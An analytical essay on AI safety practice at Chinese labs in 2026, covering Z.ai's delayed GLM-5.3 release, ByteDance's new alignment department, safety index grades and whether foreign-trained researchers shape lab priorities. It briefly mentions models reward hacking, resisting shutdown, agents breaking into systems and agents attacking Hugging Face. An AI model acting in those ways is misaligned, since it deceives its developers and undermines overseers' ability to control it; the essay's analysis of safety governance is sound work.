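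Z.ai took its most notable step in August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, but postponed the open release of the weights and initially limited the most sensitive features to approved security partners. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

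The delay gives software maintainers some time to fix their code before attackers get the same tool, but it doesn't make the model safe afterwards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai also stood to gain commercially, because the announcement advertised how good the model was and introduced a programme to scan open-source code for bugs. I still consider the delay a real sacrifice, because developers who wanted the weights had to wait while competitors kept releasing models.

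ByteDance made the largest organisational change. In October 2026 Seed announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, led by Yan Lin, who reports directly to Wu. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the department will write rules for model behaviour, build safety tests and safeguards, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Responsible AI team and part of the chat team will move into it. Seed invited ten researchers from around the world to join. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, the company promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models, and most of the jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose.

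This is still mostly a plan. It is also easy to confuse with a ByteDance department from two months earlier, which had "safety" in its name but mainly handled training data. Counting safety departments by name would therefore give ByteDance two. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists the earlier department's work as finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality.

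DeepSeek's record suggests the opposite. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing its v3.2 model. According to summaries of Concordia AI's October 2026 briefings, Moonshot has since taken steps to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek has worked on agentic reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. A company may fix this only to improve its product, but it is a standard problem in alignment research.

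### How outsiders rate them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded three of the eight developers on evidence available up to 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, assigned the grades. The table adds two American companies for comparison. In the overall score, an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Anthropic |
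|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D | B+ |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 2.66 |

Z.ai and Alibaba are effectively tied, with DeepSeek some way behind. None of the three had a published safety framework. The reviewers thought the labs' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than any independent leadership on safety, and called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". They praised Z.ai for building some safety research into its products, and Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

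xAI is an awkward case for the idea that exposure leads to safer conduct. Its researchers work in the United States, where it is easy to meet people who worry about AI risk, yet the company scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. If years in America don't produce good safety practice at an American company, a few returnees seem unlikely to produce it in Hangzhou. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chinese companies have to meet rules that xAI doesn't, and those rules probably lifted their grades.

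The grades also change faster than a lab's workforce does. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek both had a D and Alibaba had a D-. About half a year later, DeepSeek had dropped to an F and Z.ai to a D-. The mix of foreign-trained and domestically trained researchers at these labs could hardly have changed much in that time, so the drops must have another cause, such as new models, new indicators or stricter reviewers.

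Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests the models themselves, so its results don't depend on companies' promises. In May 2026 Concordia said its latest results showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But it is hard to infer a lab's attitude to safety from a higher index, because a company can improve its safeguards and still release a riskier model if the model's abilities grow faster.

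### When a blank means only silence

Tencent and MiniMax look almost inactive in the comparison, but that may be because they have published less. ByteDance looked much the same until October 2026, although it already had a Responsible AI team. In a September comparison, ByteDance would have got no credit for a department it was probably already planning.

The pledge data have similar gaps. Concordia's account names only eight of the 17 signatories, including four of the companies in this comparison. ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent could easily be among the other nine, so a blank doesn't mean a company refused to sign.

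The authorities hold some of the missing evidence. CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety teams, which outsiders would need to compare them. It also tests models but withholds most of the names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2025 round of tests covering two DeepSeek models, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Z.ai's GLM models. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The two high-risk models could be DeepSeek's only two in the test, or both could come from the other labs.

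Openness also affects the grades directly, because one of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't. A company whose staff are comfortable in English and used to dealing with foreigners probably replies more quickly to a Western organisation's questionnaire. Returnees could therefore improve a lab's grade by answering the survey, without making its models any safer.

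### Whether training and practice go together

Of the seven developers with a leader who can be classified, four have a returnee in charge or in a top scientific role: Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liang, Tang and Yan lead the other three. Three developers have taken substantial public action on severe risks beyond signing a pledge. Two of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory and ByteDance, are among the four with returnee leaders, and Z.ai is among the other three.

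If those three developers were drawn at random from the seven, at least two would be returnee-led 63% of the time. Counting Moonshot's work on cyber offence as substantial would make three of the four returnee-led developers active, compared with one of the other three. Chance would produce a pattern at least that favourable to returnees 37% of the time. Only a perfect split, with all four returnee-led developers active and none of the others, would be unlikely enough to be interesting, with a probability of one in 35.

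Z.ai and Moonshot are the clearest exception to the pattern and the closest to a matched pair. Both are start-ups with Tsinghua founders and both release open weights, but only Moonshot's founder had returned from America. Z.ai, whose leadership trained in China, has signed more safety statements than Moonshot and delayed a release for safety. But Z.ai's Tang is also a professor, which gives him more reason to attend scientific dialogues, and two companies are too few to generalize from.

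The labs differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the leader's training. Even five yes-or-no features (whether the leader trained abroad, whether the lab is large, whether it is well funded, whether the state has a stake, and whether it releases its weights) make 32 combinations, and eight labs can cover at most eight of them. A researcher would need several pairs of labs that differed in the leader's training but matched on the other four features.

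Money may explain ByteDance's safety practice just as well as Wu's career does. The company spent about 80 billion yuan on AI equipment and facilities in 2024, close to the roughly 100 billion that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent spent together, according to a brokerage estimate that 陳 cites. It can give ten safety researchers as much computing power as a model team for a small share of its budget. A smaller lab whose founder was just as worried about safety might not be able to afford that.

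Labs with state ties don't have consistently better or worse safety practices either. Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and has the fullest safety framework. DeepSeek, which Graylin reports is now partly state-owned, has the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the index.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its size and ownership change less than they differ between companies. ByteDance set up its department about twenty months after Wu arrived. He may have needed that long to win control of Seed and argue for the department. But over the same period, agents became much more capable, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Chinese regulators paid more attention to loss of control. Any of these could have persuaded a leader who had never left China to do the same.

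### What a different hiring mix would do

Suppose 30% of returnees and 20% of everyone else worry seriously about advanced AI. These are invented figures, but a gap of ten points would be fairly large for this kind of opinion. If *r* is the share of returnees in a lab, the share of worried researchers is:

*r* × 30% + (1 − *r*) × 20%

In a lab where 30% of researchers are returnees, 23% of all researchers are worried. Doubling the share of returnees to 60% raises that to 26%. In a lab of 200, this means that replacing 60 researchers with returnees adds six to the number who are worried.

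Random variation would often hide the difference. Two labs of 200, one with each mix, would have 46 and 52 worried researchers on average, but each number would vary by about six either way. A bit under a quarter of the time, the lab with half as many returnees would have more worried researchers. DeepSeek's career records leave its share of returnees uncertain, at perhaps a tenth to a quarter of its researchers, but that range would put the worried share between 21% and 22.5%.

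A much bigger gap between the groups would change this. If 60% of returnees were worried but still only 20% of the others, doubling returnees from 30% to 60% of the lab would raise its worried share from 32% to 44%. The surveys give little reason to expect a gap of that size.

Returnees might matter more by persuading their colleagues. If the larger group of returnees in the first example also convinced one in ten of the researchers who weren't worried, the share of worried researchers would rise from 26% to about 33%, so persuasion would add more than twice as much as the hiring did. Colleagues could also influence returnees, since a returnee whose colleagues find the subject silly may stop bringing it up.

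### When a few people matter more than the average

Safety practice at these labs depends on who can start a safety project, pay for it or stop a launch. Researchers don't vote on whether to release a model, and a share of either 23% or 26% would be a minority if they did.

If one person must approve each release, and the company picks that person without asking about AI risk, the chance that they are worried about it is 30% if they are a returnee and 20% if they are not. That is a ten-point difference, compared with three points from changing the hiring mix. If three people chosen this way can each block a release alone, the chance that at least one is worried is 66% if all three are returnees and 49% if none is.

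Labs don't choose their safety leads at random. A founder who thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated can find a foreign-trained or domestically trained safety lead who agrees, and can overrule one who doesn't. The founder's view probably matters more than where the safety lead trained.

How close a safety lead is to the top also matters. Yan Lin reports to Wu, who runs Seed, so a warning has to convince only one person before it reaches someone who can delay a model. But Wu is also responsible for building the models, and nothing in the published account indicates that Yan can stop one. American companies have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisers.

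Ten new hires who worry about AI safety could matter a good deal at ByteDance. In a lab of 1,000 researchers where 230 already worry about it, adding ten more would raise the share by less than one percentage point. But with their own computers and a manager who reports to the head of the lab, those ten could run tests that nobody else had time for.

The people who influence a lab's safety practice may not work there. Tse studied at Tsinghua, was affiliated with an AI governance centre that began at Oxford, and gave OpenAI outside advice on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then founded Concordia, which helps Chinese labs write safety frameworks and co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's. His foreign experience seems to have influenced that lab's safety practice, but a count of the lab's own staff would not include him. Singer and colleagues similarly trace China's AI safety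 association to a handful of well-connected experts.

New rules may give some employees more formal power. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions told companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects. These committees could become a real check on dangerous work, or they could approve whatever they receive. Their membership is worth studying, because one researcher worried about safety could have more effect on a serious committee than dozens could outside it.

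### Safety as compliance

Graylin found at WAIC that labs treat safety as a compliance duty, which leaves little room for staff opinion. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some safety institutes were paying more attention to it.

Lianhe Zaobao's account of ByteDance partly supports him. The newspaper reports that Chinese model developers had mostly handled safety and alignment within their general compliance systems, and that Seed was reportedly the first frontier lab in China to set up a separate department for them. At a company without one, a researcher worried about AI would have had to go to a department whose main job was to get products past the regulator.

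A rule that sets a minimum can hide differences between labs. Suppose staff at one lab would choose to use 2% of their computing power for safety tests and staff at another would choose 4%, but the rules require tests that take 5%. Both labs would use 5%, and outsiders couldn't tell that staff at one were more concerned about safety. If the rules required only 1%, the labs would use 2% and 4%, and the difference would be visible.

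Staff views should therefore matter most where the rules require least, and the rules seem to require rather little on frontier safety. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, says that regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and prompt reports to the government. Labs may still find the rules burdensome, because the heaviest requirements concern content. An engineer may spend weeks on politically sensitive questions but not be required to check whether the model resists being switched off.

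If many researchers were worried and had influence, we would expect their labs to do noticeably more about loss of control than the rules require. There is little sign of this. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for existential safety, and Concordia found progress on misuse but not on loss of control. Either few researchers are worried, or the worried ones can't do much about it. Loss of control is also harder to work on than misuse, because developers know fairly well how to train a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent but know less about how to make an agent reliably accept being shut down.

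Compliance doesn't explain everything the labs do. Z.ai gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of the GLM-5.3 weights and didn't present the delay as an order from the regulator. Seed's staff reportedly believe that safety and alignment determine whether a model can be used at scale, which is a business argument. A bank, for example, won't give an agent access to its accounts if the agent sometimes breaks into other systems. An engineer could support the new department for that reason while dismissing the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

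Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin and wrote in the same report, saw a different attitude at Shanghai AI Laboratory. He described Zhou as treating safety as an engineering problem, to be handled by testing a model's abilities, safety, tool use and behaviour as an agent throughout its development. The two accounts are consistent if Graylin's applies to most commercial labs and Triolo's to a state-backed laboratory whose job includes evaluation. The laboratory has no clear legal power to demand other developers' models before release, so Zhou's views have more influence on his own lab than on DeepSeek or Tencent.

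Future rules could help show whether labs do safety testing because of staff views or only to comply. If the regulator required every lab to test for loss of control and they all did the same minimum, staff views would look unimportant. If some labs kept doing more, or had started well before the rule appeared, it would be worth finding out who in those labs had asked for the testing and where they had first come across the idea.
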